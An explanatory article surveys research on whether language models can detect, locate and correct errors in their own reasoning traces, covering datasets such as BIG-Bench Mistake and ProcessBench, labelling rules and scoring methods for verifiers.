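# Finding and fixing errors in language model reasoning

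## Finding a mistake and fixing it are separate abilities

Error correction in language models is the study of these models' ability to notice, locate and fix mistakes in their own reasoning. A language model is a program that generates text a small piece at a time, with each piece depending on everything before it. Around 2022, researchers showed that language models solve more arithmetic and logic problems when they write out their working before the answer, a practice called chain-of-thought prompting. Developers have since trained models to do this. Reasoning models are language models that have learned to write long working before they answer, usually through reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful outputs).

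A trace is the sequence of reasoning steps that a model writes before its final answer. What counts as one step is partly a convention. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, had their model write one line at a time and numbered each line. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, built a tool for displaying traces and split them into sentences. The size of the steps limits how precisely anyone can locate an error.

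### A right answer from a faulty trace

Tyen and colleagues print a short trace by PaLM 2, a Google model, which had to put four words in alphabetical order: hypochlorite, ponderosa, phone, credulity. In outline it runs:

- Thought 1 gives the first letter of each word and its place in the alphabet: h (8), p (16), p (16) and c (3).
- Thought 2 puts "credulity" first and "hypochlorite" second, and leaves "ponderosa" and "phone" tied behind them.
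- Thought 3 takes the second letters of the tied pair, o (15) and h (8).
- Thought 4 places "phone" before "ponderosa", then gives the combined order as credulity, phone, ponderosa.
- Thought 5 gives the answer: credulity, hypochlorite, phone, ponderosa.

The answer is right, but the trace contains a mistake. Thought 4 leaves out "hypochlorite", and a model that copied its order into the answer would have returned three words instead of four. Thought 4 is therefore the first error, meaning the earliest wrong step in the trace. Researchers single out the first error since later steps may be wrong only because they build on it, and the people who labelled these traces stopped at the first wrong step they found. Here, the missing word reappears in the next step. The trace does not show where the model got it, since both Thought 2 and the original question contain it.

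The error is also hard to spot because every comparison in Thought 4 is true. "Credulity" does come before "phone", and "phone" before "ponderosa". Someone checking the line would find the error only by going back to the list and counting the words.

Right answers from faulty traces are common enough to matter. For the word-sorting task, Tyen and colleagues picked 300 traces, 255 with a wrong answer and 45 with a right one, and the labellers found a mistake in 266. At least 11 of the 45 right answers therefore came from faulty traces. In a logical deduction task with the same split, the labellers found mistakes in 294 of 300 traces, so at least 39 of the 45 right answers came from faulty traces. Wrong answers can also come from traces with no labelled mistake. In multi-step arithmetic, 255 traces ended in a wrong answer but only 238 contained a labelled mistake. Some of that gap may be an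 artefact, because the researchers had removed a faulty opening step, common to all the arithmetic traces, before the labellers saw them.

More recent work has found the same thing in models reasoning over supplied documents. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) had people label the steps of 437 reasoning traces from ten models. Of the traces with at least one step that the documents did not support, 49.5% still reached the right answer. This share does not estimate the rate in everyday use, because the researchers chose traces on which automatic judges had disagreed.

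Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, used artificial word problems whose quantities and dependencies they knew exactly, so a program could check every step. They trained small models only on valid traces for problems of up to 15 operations. On 15-operation problems, 0.5% of right answers came with an invalid trace, but the share rose to 31.6% on 23-operation problems, which were longer than any in training. About half of those invalid traces passed every check of form and arithmetic, and failed only when the program compared them with the problem. The dropped word in Thought 4 is a similar fault. These models are tiny by current standards, so the percentages are weak evidence about frontier systems, but the experiment shows that training only on valid traces is not enough to ensure that right answers come with valid traces.

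All such evidence is limited because a trace is text that a model produced, and it may not record the computation that led to the answer. Finding an error in a trace therefore locates the error only in the text. Puduppully and colleagues caution that an invalid trace does not prove that the model did no useful reasoning internally.

### Verdict, location and repair

Detection is deciding whether a trace contains any error. For the word-sorting trace, the right answer is yes, even though its final answer is correct. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) instead counts a solution as erroneous when its final answer differs from the known one, so by that definition the word-sorting trace has no error. Figures for "error detection" from different papers may therefore measure different things.

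A verifier is a model, program or person that judges a trace or its steps. The model that wrote the trace can act as its own verifier. A process reward model is a verifier trained to score each step for correctness. A verifier can miss an error, for example by passing Thought 4, or raise a false alarm by marking a correct trace or step, such as Thought 2, as wrong.

Localization is naming the step at which the first error occurs, which in this example is "Thought 4". It requires more than judging whether a solution contains an error, and a model can do one without the other. In *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) separately tested whether models could detect an error, locate its step, identify its type and correct it. They used school-level maths solutions into which GPT-4 had inserted a single mistake. On one of their two problem sets,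 GPT-3.5 detected the error in 55% of cases and named the right step in 15%.

Correction means producing a right answer or a sound trace after an earlier attempt contained an error. In the word-sorting trace, correction would mean rewriting Thought 4 to put "hypochlorite" back between "credulity" and "phone"; Thought 5 could stay unchanged. A test that counts only final answers would give no credit for this correction because the answer was already right, but the score could drop if the rewrite made the answer wrong.

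The usual way to attempt a repair is backtracking, which means cutting a trace just before the suspected error and generating the rest again. In the word-sorting trace, that means keeping Thoughts 1 to 3 and having the model continue from there with a new Thought 4. The kept part is called a clean prefix if it contains no error. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a failed localization as one that leaves the true first mistake in the prefix, but that is true only when the guess is too late. If a verifier picked Thought 5, the model would continue from the faulty Thought 4. If it picked Thought 3, the model would lose one sound step but still restart from a clean prefix. An exact-match score counts both guesses as equally wrong, although the early one does far less harm.

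A model can also correct mistakes that it fails to recognise. Li collected the wrong solutions that three older models gave to grade-school maths problems, and asked each model whether its solution was correct. Claude 3 Haiku recognised 15 of its 148 wrong solutions as wrong. When a separate prompt told it to check its work and correct any errors, it reached the right answer on 43, at least 28 of which must be solutions that it had judged correct. The most likely explanation is that the model solved the problem again and did better the second time. GPT-3.5 showed the opposite pattern, recognising 137 of its 168 wrong solutions and correcting 45. However, Li asked only about wrong solutions, so the 137 may partly reflect a tendency to call any solution wrong. The same doubt applies to the 55% that Li, Wang and colleagues found for GPT-3.5.

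### The claim of 2023

Researchers long treated the three abilities as one, called self-correction. They showed a model its own answer, asked it to review that answer, and then asked for a better one. Several groups reported that this worked. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested intrinsic self-correction, in which the model gets no outside feedback, and found that it mostly lowered accuracy. GPT-4's accuracy on a sample of grade-school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of common sense fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

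Huang and colleagues also explained some earlier successes. Two well-known methods, RCI and Reflexion, had relied on an oracle, which is true information supplied by the experimenters, such as the known answer or a human label. The procedure used the oracle to stop once the model had the right answer, so the model couldn't then change it to a wrong one. When Huang and colleagues used the same stopping rule, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on the maths problems. But someone who already has the answer has little need of the model. In their survey of this literature, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues class such set-ups as unrealistic and identify producing feedback, rather than acting on it, as the bottleneck.

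A fall from 95.5% to 89.0% could have several causes. The model could have mistaken sound reasoning for faulty reasoning, noticed an error but blamed the wrong step, or found the right step and rewritten it badly. Tyen and colleagues split the process into two tasks to find the cause. "Mistake finding" combines detection and localization by asking the model to give the number of the first bad step or say that there is none. "Output correction" gives the model the mistake's location from an oracle, so the model only has to fix it.

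The paper's title states its result, that language models cannot find reasoning errors but can correct them once told where the error is. The best of five models got just over half of the locations right, and backtracking from the true location did more good than harm on wrong answers.

"Correct" has a narrow sense in this claim. In the backtracking experiment, the model gets the question and its own steps from before the mistake, and continues from there. It doesn't see the faulty step, and nobody tells it what the mistake was. Samanta and colleagues find the success "perhaps unsurprising" because continuing from a correct prefix takes only the abilities that the first attempt took. This seems right as a point about what the experiment shows of a model's understanding, but the practical value is a separate question. Tyen (2024), in *Can large language models identify and correct their mistakes?*,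 a plain-language account of the work, points out that knowing where a mistake lies is different from knowing the right answer. In most real uses nobody has the answer, but somebody might still be able to see that a step does not follow. If a step number alone is enough for a repair, outside help becomes much easier to provide.

Easy ways to find errors matter because people cannot read everything that models write. Chen and colleagues gave nine experienced users of reasoning models a trace with errors in it and asked them to find the faulty steps and their causes. Several complained that such traces were too long and had no summary, and four could not follow how premises led to conclusions. One asked for a tool that would go through the steps and flag possible errors. The online survey was small and meant to guide software design, but most participants already read traces at least sometimes.

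Mathematics has the same shortage on a larger scale. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-generated manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, call the release "industrial pollution". The phrase is polemical, but their point that human attention is finite does not depend on it. El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, shows how much people can gain by knowing which part of the checking they must do themselves. El Louadi measured the size of the proofs and formal statements for ten results that OpenAI had published in August 2026. The proofs were written in Lean, a language in which a program can verify every step, and came to 20.6 megabytes. Experts still had to read the formal statements to check that each one expressed the intended question, but these came to 55.6 kilobytes,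 or one part in 379.

Most traces are in ordinary prose, which no program can verify line by line. If the 2023 claim is right, a person or a separate verifier could find the first bad step in these traces, and the model could rewrite from there. A model's report that its own reasoning has no errors would also be little reassurance, because models are bad at finding them.

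## Labelling the first faulty step and scoring a search for it

To test whether a model can find the first error in a trace, researchers need traces in which someone has already labelled that error. They collect traces from a model, split each one into steps, and ask people to read the steps in order until they find a wrong one. The readers record the number of that step and leave any later steps unlabelled. If they find no wrong step, they record "no error".

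Tyen and colleagues built BIG-Bench Mistake, the dataset behind the 2023 claim, from five tasks in BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests for language models. The tasks are sorting words, tracking objects that people swap, logical deduction, multi-step arithmetic, and closing a string of open brackets in the right order (known as Dyck languages). PaLM 2 did badly on all five. Anyone can check the working, and there is little room for argument over what counts as a mistake. At least three people labelled each trace in the first four tasks, and the majority label was used.

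The bracket traces varied so little that a program did most of the labelling, by comparing each line with the line a correct procedure would give. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) also used a program to label steps in synthetic arithmetic and logic problems, where a step such as "15 + 7 = 22" is easy to evaluate automatically. Few kinds of reasoning are regular enough for this. For grade-school word problems, they had a stronger language model judge the steps and reviewed a substantial part of its labels by hand.

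### Steps after the first error

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, introduced PRM800K, a collection of about 800,000 step labels for training process reward models. One of its problems asks for the largest number that divides both 200,000 and 20! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20). A version of GPT-4 answered in 16 steps:

- Steps 1 and 2 state the goal and propose factoring both numbers into primes.
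- Step 3 factors 200,000 as 2⁹ × 5⁴, which is actually 320,000.
- Steps 4 to 13 factor 20! correctly, without using Step 3.
- Step 14 gives the rule for combining the results: take the lowest power of each shared prime.
- Step 15 applies the rule and gets 2⁹ and 5⁴.
- Step 16 multiplies these and answers 320,000. The right answer is 40,000.

The labeller marked Step 3 as wrong and stopped. Steps 4 to 14 would have been easy to label, since they are all true. Steps 15 and 16 are harder to label because they contain a false result, but a careful person who accepted Step 3 would have written the same thing. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) cite this ambiguity in *ProcessBench* as their reason for asking only about the earliest error.

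Lightman and colleagues also stopped at the first mistake because they wanted to compare step labels with verdicts on whole solutions, and labelling later steps would have given the step labels an even larger advantage in information. Stopping there also limits the labelling work. When there is no known final answer to check against, judging a solution already means looking for its first mistake, so recording its location takes little extra effort. Backtracking also needs only the first error.

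Some researchers do label the later steps, but they disagree about how. The labels for the baseline verifiers in *AutoPRM* (2024) mark every step after the first significant error as incorrect. In the factoring trace, this would mark eleven true steps as incorrect, including a correct factorization of 20!, and a verifier trained on such labels could learn to reject sound steps. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, follow competition marking, in which a step that derives from an earlier mistake gets no credit. Under their rule, Steps 15 and 16 are wrong and Steps 4 to 14 are right.

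*AudioProcessBench* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed rule for inherited errors in traces where models reason about sound recordings. A later step counts as wrong if it makes a new mistake or relies on an earlier one to advance the reasoning, for example by ruling out an answer. A step that only restates the reasoning so far counts as right. An inherited error is given the same type as the original error. For example, if one step mentions a dog's bark that isn't in the recording and a later step picks an answer because of the bark, both count as errors about what is in the recording.

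This rule shows more fully how far a mistake spreads, but the labeller has to work out what each step depends on. It also makes the number of wrong steps a poor measure of how many mistakes were made. Of the 23,497 steps in the audio set, 41.3% are wrong, and that share would rise if the models continued for longer after each mistake. The choice of rule matters less for a test of localization, because labelling the later steps does not change which step contains the first error.

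### Where the traces come from

BIG-Bench Mistake and PRM800K each use traces from a single model, and both sets of researchers deliberately chose traces that were likely to contain mistakes. In Tyen and colleagues' four hand-labelled tasks, 85% of the traces had wrong answers. Lightman and colleagues mostly showed their labellers "convincing" failures, which were solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high rating from their best process reward model at the time. This is a sensible use of labellers' time when the aim is to train a better verifier, but it leaves few error-free traces for measuring false alarms.

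ProcessBench has more variety. Zheng and colleagues collected solutions from twelve open models to problems ranging from grade-school arithmetic to mathematical Olympiads. The models divided their solutions into paragraphs very unevenly, so the researchers used another model to re-divide them into steps of more similar size. They then took equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers. The numbers of error-free and faulty solutions still differed, because annotators found errors in many solutions with right answers: 3.5% of those in GSM8K (the easiest of the four problem sets), 18.8% in MATH, 32.2% in OlympiadBench and 51.8% in Omni-MATH.

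The traces in Hard2Verify come from much stronger models answering 80 recent competition problems. Most of the questions are open-ended, so a verifier cannot rely on having seen the final answer. Pandit and colleagues report more than 500 hours of human work for 200 traces, or at least two and a half hours per trace and 16 minutes per step, which keeps such datasets small.

| Dataset | Source of traces | Problems | Size | Clean traces |
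|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Mistake | PaLM 2 | Five simple tasks that need no expertise | 2,186 traces | 478 (22%) |
| PRM800K | A version of GPT-4 | Competition maths at school level | About 75,000 traces | About 14% |
| ProcessBench | Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families | Grade-school to Olympiad maths | 3,400 traces | 1,179 (35%) |
| Hard2Verify | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 | Recent Olympiad-level maths, mostly open-ended | 200 traces | 4 of the 72 by Claude Sonnet 4 |

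The errors in all four datasets are natural, meaning that the models made them without being asked to. Researchers can instead plant errors in correct solutions, as Li, Wang and colleagues did using GPT-4. Planting takes little effort and the error's location is known, but planted errors may not resemble the ones models make on their own. Natural errors are therefore a better test of how a verifier will perform in use, though someone has to find them first.

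### Harder problems, less certain labels

People find the same errors on simple tasks. Tyen and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha ranged from 0.979 for word sorting to 0.998 for tracking swapped objects. The annotators had a set of guidelines but no special knowledge.

The ProcessBench annotators had doctoral-level mathematical training and had passed an exam. Many still hesitated over the harder problems until Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions. Three people first read each trace. If they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth joined, and the trace stayed in the dataset only if three of them gave the same label. Among the retained faulty traces, the first three readers had all agreed on 66.7% in GSM8K, 59.4% in MATH, 52.8% in OlympiadBench and 47.8% in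 Omni-MATH. Agreement on clean traces was higher but also fell, from 95.9% to 80.1%.

Those figures make the annotation process look more reliable than it was, because they leave out the traces on which no three readers agreed. The researchers discarded about 30% of all traces during annotation. ProcessBench therefore lacks many of the cases that people found hardest to judge, and a verifier may do worse on an unfiltered sample of Olympiad solutions than its score suggests.

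*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) shows more directly that people can often tell a derivation has gone wrong without agreeing on where. The team collected 237 traces by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a question set hard enough that leading models still failed much of it. In a pilot, six annotators independently labelled 18 traces. Pairs of annotators agreed 93.0% of the time on whether the final answer was right, 85.9% on whether the trace contained an error, and only 43.4% on the exact step of the first error. Allowing a difference of one step raised the last figure to 64.3%.

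The pilot was small, and its figures are raw agreement rates, which are not on the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha. But raw rates include agreement by chance, so correcting for it would widen the gap with BIG-Bench Mistake.

The main study had the same problem. Physicists labelled 174 of the traces, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 separately debated all 237. The physicists and the models agreed on whether an error existed in 79.3% of the traces that both covered. When both named a step, they named the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% for random choice. The lead author settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed each label. This was probably the best available procedure, but some of the final labels are one informed person's judgement.

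A verifier that disagrees with such a label may be right. On material this hard, a perfect localization score would partly reflect agreement with the labellers' habits, and scores are not directly comparable with those on word sorting.

### What counts as an error

Many disagreements are about the labelling rules more than the physics. In the pilot, the largest source of disagreement in discussion was exploratory reasoning, in which a model tries an approach and drops it when it fails. Yeadon and colleagues decided that exploring is not an error, but that a false claim made while exploring is. For example, it is not an error for a model to apply conservation of energy correctly and then abandon the idea. If it applies the law incorrectly, that step is the first error, even if the model later corrects it.

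They did not mark a step wrong just because it left out a proof or asserted something plausible without support. If the model skipped a derivation and the next step was false, they labelled the false step. In Hard2Verify, by contrast, a step earns no credit if it relies on a result that the trace has not properly justified. ProcessBench also counts missing justifications as errors when they affect the validity of the solution. The same step could therefore be labelled sound in one dataset and the first error in another.

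PRM800K is stricter in a different way. Its instructions let a step pass only if it is reasonable, correct and limited to computations that are easy to verify. Read literally, they require a true step to be labelled wrong if it contains too much arithmetic at once.

Datasets also differ in whether they label errors that don't affect the answer. Yeadon and colleagues always label the earliest false statement. In an example they give annotators, Step 2 of a trace uses a drop height of 2R instead of the R given in the problem, and a separate mistake in Step 7 determines the final number. Annotators label Step 2, so they don't have to make the harder judgement of which mistake made the answer wrong.

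Zhao, Yan and colleagues, by contrast, had two models label the audio traces before people reviewed them, and told the models to count a false claim only if a later step relied on it or the final answer contained it. This difference would matter a good deal for the physics traces, 24 of which reach the right answer despite an error. Eight of these errors were exploratory or later repaired, and seven were side remarks that the answer did not need. Most of those 15 would probably not count under the audio rule, and their traces would be labelled error-free unless they contained another error. Only two of the 24 traces had a substantive failure in the argument for the answer.

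### Scoring the search

Exact-step accuracy is the share of traces on which a verifier's answer matches the label, which is the number of the first faulty step or "no error" for a clean trace. Tyen and colleagues used this score. It is easy to understand, but it depends on the mix of faulty and clean traces. A verifier that always answered "no error" would score 12% on the four hand-labelled tasks in BIG-Bench Mistake, 34% on the full set of bracket traces and 35% on ProcessBench.

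Later benchmarks therefore score faulty and clean traces separately before combining the results. Let *a* be the share of faulty traces on which the verifier names the right step, and *b* the share of clean traces that it passes. Balanced accuracy is the ordinary average:

balanced accuracy = (*a* + *b*) / 2

ProcessBench instead uses the harmonic mean, which its makers call the F1 score:

F1 = 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*)

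A verifier that finds the right step in 60% of faulty traces and passes 90% of clean ones has a balanced accuracy of 75%, the average of the two figures. Its F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × 0.6 × 0.9 / 1.5, or 72%. F1 falls further below the average as the gap between the two figures grows. A verifier that always answers "no error" finds none of the faulty steps and passes every clean trace, so it has a balanced accuracy of 50% but an F1 of 0.

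Models do fail in this lopsided way. On the grade-school part of ProcessBench, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct passed every clean trace but found the error in only 15.5% of the faulty ones, for an F1 of 26.8%. Llama 3 8B had the opposite fault, finding 42.5% of the errors but passing only 7.8% of the clean traces, for an F1 of 13.1%.

The name "F1" can be confusing because it usually means the harmonic mean of recall (the share of errors that a verifier catches) and precision (the share of its alarms that are right). Pandit and colleagues call the ProcessBench version "balanced F1" for this reason. Neither balanced score measures precision, which depends on how common errors are. Suppose a verifier flags 80% of faulty traces and 10% of clean ones. Its precision is 89% if half of all traces are faulty, but only 30% if one in twenty is.

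"Balanced accuracy" also has two meanings. Yeadon and colleagues use it for detection, where an alarm anywhere in a faulty trace counts as a success and a coin toss scores 50%. Pandit and colleagues use it for finding the first error, where the verifier must identify the right step. They still treat 50% as the level of random guessing, which is much too high. A verifier that flagged half of all traces at random and then picked one of ten steps at random would be right on 50% of clean traces but only 5% of faulty ones, giving a balanced accuracy of 27.5% and an F1 of about 9%. Pandit and colleagues place one process reward model well below random guessing even though its F1 was 37.3%.

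None of these scores shows which way a verifier misses. Yeadon and colleagues sort the results on faulty traces into four groups:

- **Early:** the verifier flags a step before the first error.
- **Exact:** it flags the first error itself.
- **Late:** it flags a step after the first error.
- **Missed:** it raises no alarm, or names no step.

This breakdown is more useful than a single figure for anyone who plans to backtrack, because only late flags leave the error in the prefix. Two verifiers that find the exact step equally often could still differ greatly in how many traces they make repairable.

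Some exact hits are luck. If a verifier flags every faulty trace and each has ten steps, picking steps at random would be right 10% of the time. If it flags only 60% of them, the chance rate is 6%, because it cannot hit a target in a trace that it passes. Yeadon and colleagues correct for this with a skill score, where *L* is the observed rate of exact hits and *L*₀ is the rate from placing the same number of flags at random:

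skill = (*L* − *L*₀) / (1 − *L*₀)

A score of 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. The correction for chance matters most when researchers accept near misses. For verifiers without the reference answer, counting a flag within one step of the label as a hit raised the average hit rate from 0.261 to 0.372. The chance rate rose even more, by 0.136, and the skill score stayed at 0.20, so the higher hit rate did not reflect any extra ability.

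Even the corrected score may somewhat overstate a verifier's skill, because it assumes that a guesser would pick every step with equal probability. In ProcessBench, a large share of errors fall in the first few steps, so a verifier could beat random guessing just by always picking an early step.

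## Testing whether a model can find the first faulty step

Tyen and colleagues gave the traces in BIG-Bench Mistake to five models: GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo from OpenAI, and Gemini Pro and PaLM 2 from Google. Every prompt included three worked examples, and the score was exact-step accuracy. The researchers asked in three ways:

- In the whole-trace format, the model sees the complete trace and answers at once with a step number or "No".
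- In the yes/no format, the model sees the trace up to one step and says whether that step is correct. The researchers repeat this for every step, without showing the model its earlier verdicts, and take the first "No" as its answer.
- In the written-reasoning format, the procedure is the same, but the model writes out a check of each step before giving its verdict.

For the word-sorting trace in which Thought 4 drops "hypochlorite", the whole-trace format needs one call to the model, and the other two formats need five each, one per step. If the model wrongly rejects Thought 2, its answer is "Thought 2", even if it also rejects Thought 4.

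### Results by task

GPT-4 had the best overall score, 52.87%, in the yes/no format. GPT-4 Turbo reached 48.33% in the same format, and none of the other three models reached 25% in any format. The human labellers, by contrast, had almost always agreed with each other. GPT-4's scores were:

| Task | Average steps | Whole trace | Yes/no per step | Written reasoning per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
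| Word sorting | 11.7 | 35.0% | 44.3% | 34.0% |
| Tracking swapped objects | 5.4 | 62.3% | 65.3% | 90.7% |
| Logical deduction | 8.3 | 40.7% | 67.7% | 10.3% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 5.0 | 44.0% | 42.7% | 41.0% |
| Closing brackets | 24.5 | 17.1% | 44.3% | 41.0% |
| Average of the five tasks | | 39.8% | 52.9% | 43.4% |

GPT-4 got both its best result, 90.67% on tracking objects, and its worst, 10.33% on logical deduction, in the written-reasoning format. GPT-3.5 Turbo and PaLM 2 also did better at tracking objects when they wrote out their checks, and much worse at logical deduction, so the cause is probably something about the task or its prompt rather than GPT-4. A single figure for "mistake finding" depends heavily on how researchers prompt the model.

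### More checks, more false alarms

About four in five traces in the dataset contain an error, so a format that makes a model report more errors can raise its overall score even if the model rejects many clean traces. Tyen and colleagues therefore scored clean and faulty traces separately as well. On the bracket task, GPT-4 passed 98% of clean traces in the whole-trace format but located only 7% of the errors. In the yes/no format, it passed 79% and located 41%. With written reasoning, the share of errors it located rose only to 44%, while the share of clean traces it passed fell to 14%. The bracket task had few clean traces, so its clean-trace percentages are rough, but GPT-4's pass rate on clean arithmetic traces also fell across the three formats, from 53% to 47% to 27%.

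Tyen and colleagues suggest that the number of outputs is to blame. If a model has some chance of reporting a mistake each time it answers, more answers per trace make at least one report more likely. Suppose that a verifier wrongly rejects a share *p* of sound steps, and that its verdicts are independent of each other. A clean trace of *n* steps then passes with probability

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a verifier wrongly flags 5% of correct steps, independently of one another, it will pass 77% of error-free five-step traces but only 36% of error-free 20-step traces. To pass 90% of the 20-step traces, it would need a false alarm rate of about 0.5% per step. Real false alarms probably cluster in traces with confusing wording, so more error-free traces would pass at the same average rate. Even so, a verifier that seems reliable on single steps can wrongly flag most long traces that contain no errors.

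False alarms also make localization worse on faulty traces, since only the first "No" counts. If the first error is at Step 10, a verifier that wrongly rejects 5% of sound steps has a 63% chance of accepting all nine steps before the error. Its localization score on such traces therefore can't exceed 63%, even if it recognises every error it reaches.

But the number of calls cannot be the whole explanation, because it is the same in the yes/no and written-reasoning formats. For the bracket task, which averages 24.5 steps, working the formula backwards gives a false alarm rate per step of about 1% for GPT-4's yes/no answers and about 8% for its written checks. Writing out the checks seems to have made GPT-4 stricter about each step.

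Strictness can change even when the number of calls stays the same. In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made newer verifiers stricter or more lenient by altering their internal activations. When they applied the same change to every solution, they saw the same trade-off, with stricter verifiers finding more errors but rejecting more correct solutions.

Better checking can sometimes catch more errors without rejecting many more clean traces. On the object-tracking task, written reasoning raised the share of errors that GPT-4 located from 63% to 92%, while the share of clean traces it passed fell only from 82.5% to 80%. Writing things down makes it easier to follow a few swaps, so GPT-4 was probably checking these steps more accurately and not just more harshly.

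### Noticing an error without finding it

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *MR-GSM8K*, tested whether models could detect wrong solutions and find the first faulty step in them. They used the same 2,999 solutions for both tasks, which a small maths model had written for grade-school problems and variations on them. GPT-4 Turbo flagged 91.8% of the wrong solutions but identified the first faulty step in only 48.8%. In 46.3% it also gave the right reason for the error, so when it found the right step, it nearly always explained the error correctly.

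GPT-4 Turbo flagged 91.8% of the wrong solutions partly because it tended to reject solutions in general, including 30.5% of the correct ones. When Zeng and colleagues added three worked examples to the prompt, the model rejected fewer solutions of both kinds, 84.2% of the wrong ones and 17.0% of the correct ones, but its accuracy at locating the first faulty step rose slightly, to 51.7%.

GPT-3.5 Turbo was more extreme, flagging 93.8% of wrong solutions and 83.7% of correct ones when given no examples. This adds to the doubt about the high detection rate Li found for GPT-3.5 on its own wrong solutions.

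The gap between detecting an error and locating it is sometimes smaller. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 detected 93.0% of planted errors in grade-school solutions and named the right step for 84.3%. On their second problem set, the figures were 91.7% and 71.4%. Planted errors may be easier to locate than the natural ones in Zeng and colleagues' set. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (2024) also reports that every method it compared generally had more trouble with individual steps than with whole solutions.

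### Mistake-finding as a guide to the answer

People often check their working to decide whether to trust an answer, and Tyen and colleagues tested whether this works for models. If a model reported a mistake anywhere in a trace, they counted that as a prediction that the final answer was wrong, and otherwise as a prediction that it was right.

The score for these predictions uses the standard F1, not the ProcessBench version. It is the average of the F1 for wrong answers and the F1 for right answers, weighted by how common each is. A rule that calls every trace wrong does well on this measure because 85% of the answers are wrong. Its precision on wrong answers is 85% and its recall is 100%, for an F1 of 91.9%. Its F1 on right answers is 0, so the weighted average is 0.85 × 91.9%, or about 78%.

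About two-thirds of the 60 combinations of model, task and format failed to beat the baseline of 78, the score for always calling the trace wrong. GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the baseline almost exactly on the object-tracking task with written reasoning, where it rejected every clean trace. GPT-4 did better in the yes/no format, beating the baseline on four of the five tasks, but its average was still only about 82. Tyen describes the strategy as "not much better" than the baseline.

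The test penalises some correct mistake-finding. On logical deduction, at least 39 of the 45 right answers came from faulty traces. A perfect mistake-finder would flag all of those traces, but each flag would count as an error, so its score could not exceed about 83. GPT-4 Turbo scored 86.5 in the whole-trace format, which is possible only if it passed some faulty traces that had right answers. On this task, a higher score can mean that a model judged the answer and overlooked faults in the reasoning.

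The scores help explain why GPT-4 scored just 24 on logical deduction with written reasoning. To score so far below 78, it must have found no error in at least four in five of the traces with wrong answers. Most of its failures on this task therefore came from missing the error altogether, rather than from false alarms.

The word-sorting results show the opposite problem. In the whole-trace format, GPT-4 Turbo scored 87.7 at predicting whether the answer was correct, well above the baseline, but located only 32.7% of the errors. Such a model could help someone decide which answers to distrust, but it would be unreliable for choosing where to backtrack.

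### From simple tasks to mathematics

A year later, Zheng and colleagues tested many more models on ProcessBench. They combined two of the earlier formats by showing the model the whole solution and asking it to critique the steps in order, then give the number of the first faulty one. Among models not specially trained to reason at length, GPT-4o had the highest average F1, 61.9%. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, scored 61.2%.

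The results for GPT-4o and another open model, Llama 3.3 70B, show two ways of getting worse as the problems get harder:

| Problem set | GPT-4o: errors located | GPT-4o: clean traces passed | GPT-4o: F1 | Llama 3.3: errors located | Llama 3.3: clean traces passed | Llama 3.3: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 70.0% | 91.2% | 79.2% | 72.5% | 96.9% | 82.9% |
| MATH | 54.4% | 76.6% | 63.6% | 43.3% | 94.6% | 59.4% |
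| OlympiadBench | 45.8% | 58.4% | 51.4% | 31.0% | 94.1% | 46.7% |
| Omni-MATH | 45.2% | 65.6% | 53.5% | 28.2% | 90.5% | 43.0% |

Llama 3.3 continued to accept error-free solutions but missed more and more errors. GPT-4o became less accurate on both error-free and faulty solutions, and on OlympiadBench it wrongly rejected more than 40% of the error-free ones. The comparison slightly favours Llama 3.3, because Zheng and colleagues took a majority vote over eight of its attempts but used only one attempt by GPT-4o.

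The main finding of 2023, that ordinary models often failed to locate the first error, also held in mathematics. On the three harder problem sets, even GPT-4o missed or misplaced about half of the first errors. Since ProcessBench scores are F1 figures, the fairest comparison with the earlier test is the share of faulty traces on which the model named the right step. On this measure, GPT-4 averaged 50% across the five simple tasks in the yes/no format, and GPT-4o averaged 54% across the four sets of maths problems.

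Tasks that are easy for people are not always easy for models to check. GPT-4o located 70% of the errors in grade-school maths, while GPT-4 located 39% of those in word sorting in its best format. The difference may be partly due to length, since faulty GSM8K solutions average 5.3 steps and word-sorting traces average 11.7. Length also makes the decline within ProcessBench harder to interpret, because the faulty Olympiad-level solutions are longer, at nearly nine steps, as well as harder.

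### Whose errors were these?

The five tasks in BIG-Bench Mistake are artificial, as Tyen and colleagues acknowledge. Failures on such clear-cut tasks are striking but weak evidence of how often the same models would miss an error in a legal argument or a medical explanation. ProcessBench covers more realistic problems, but only in mathematics.

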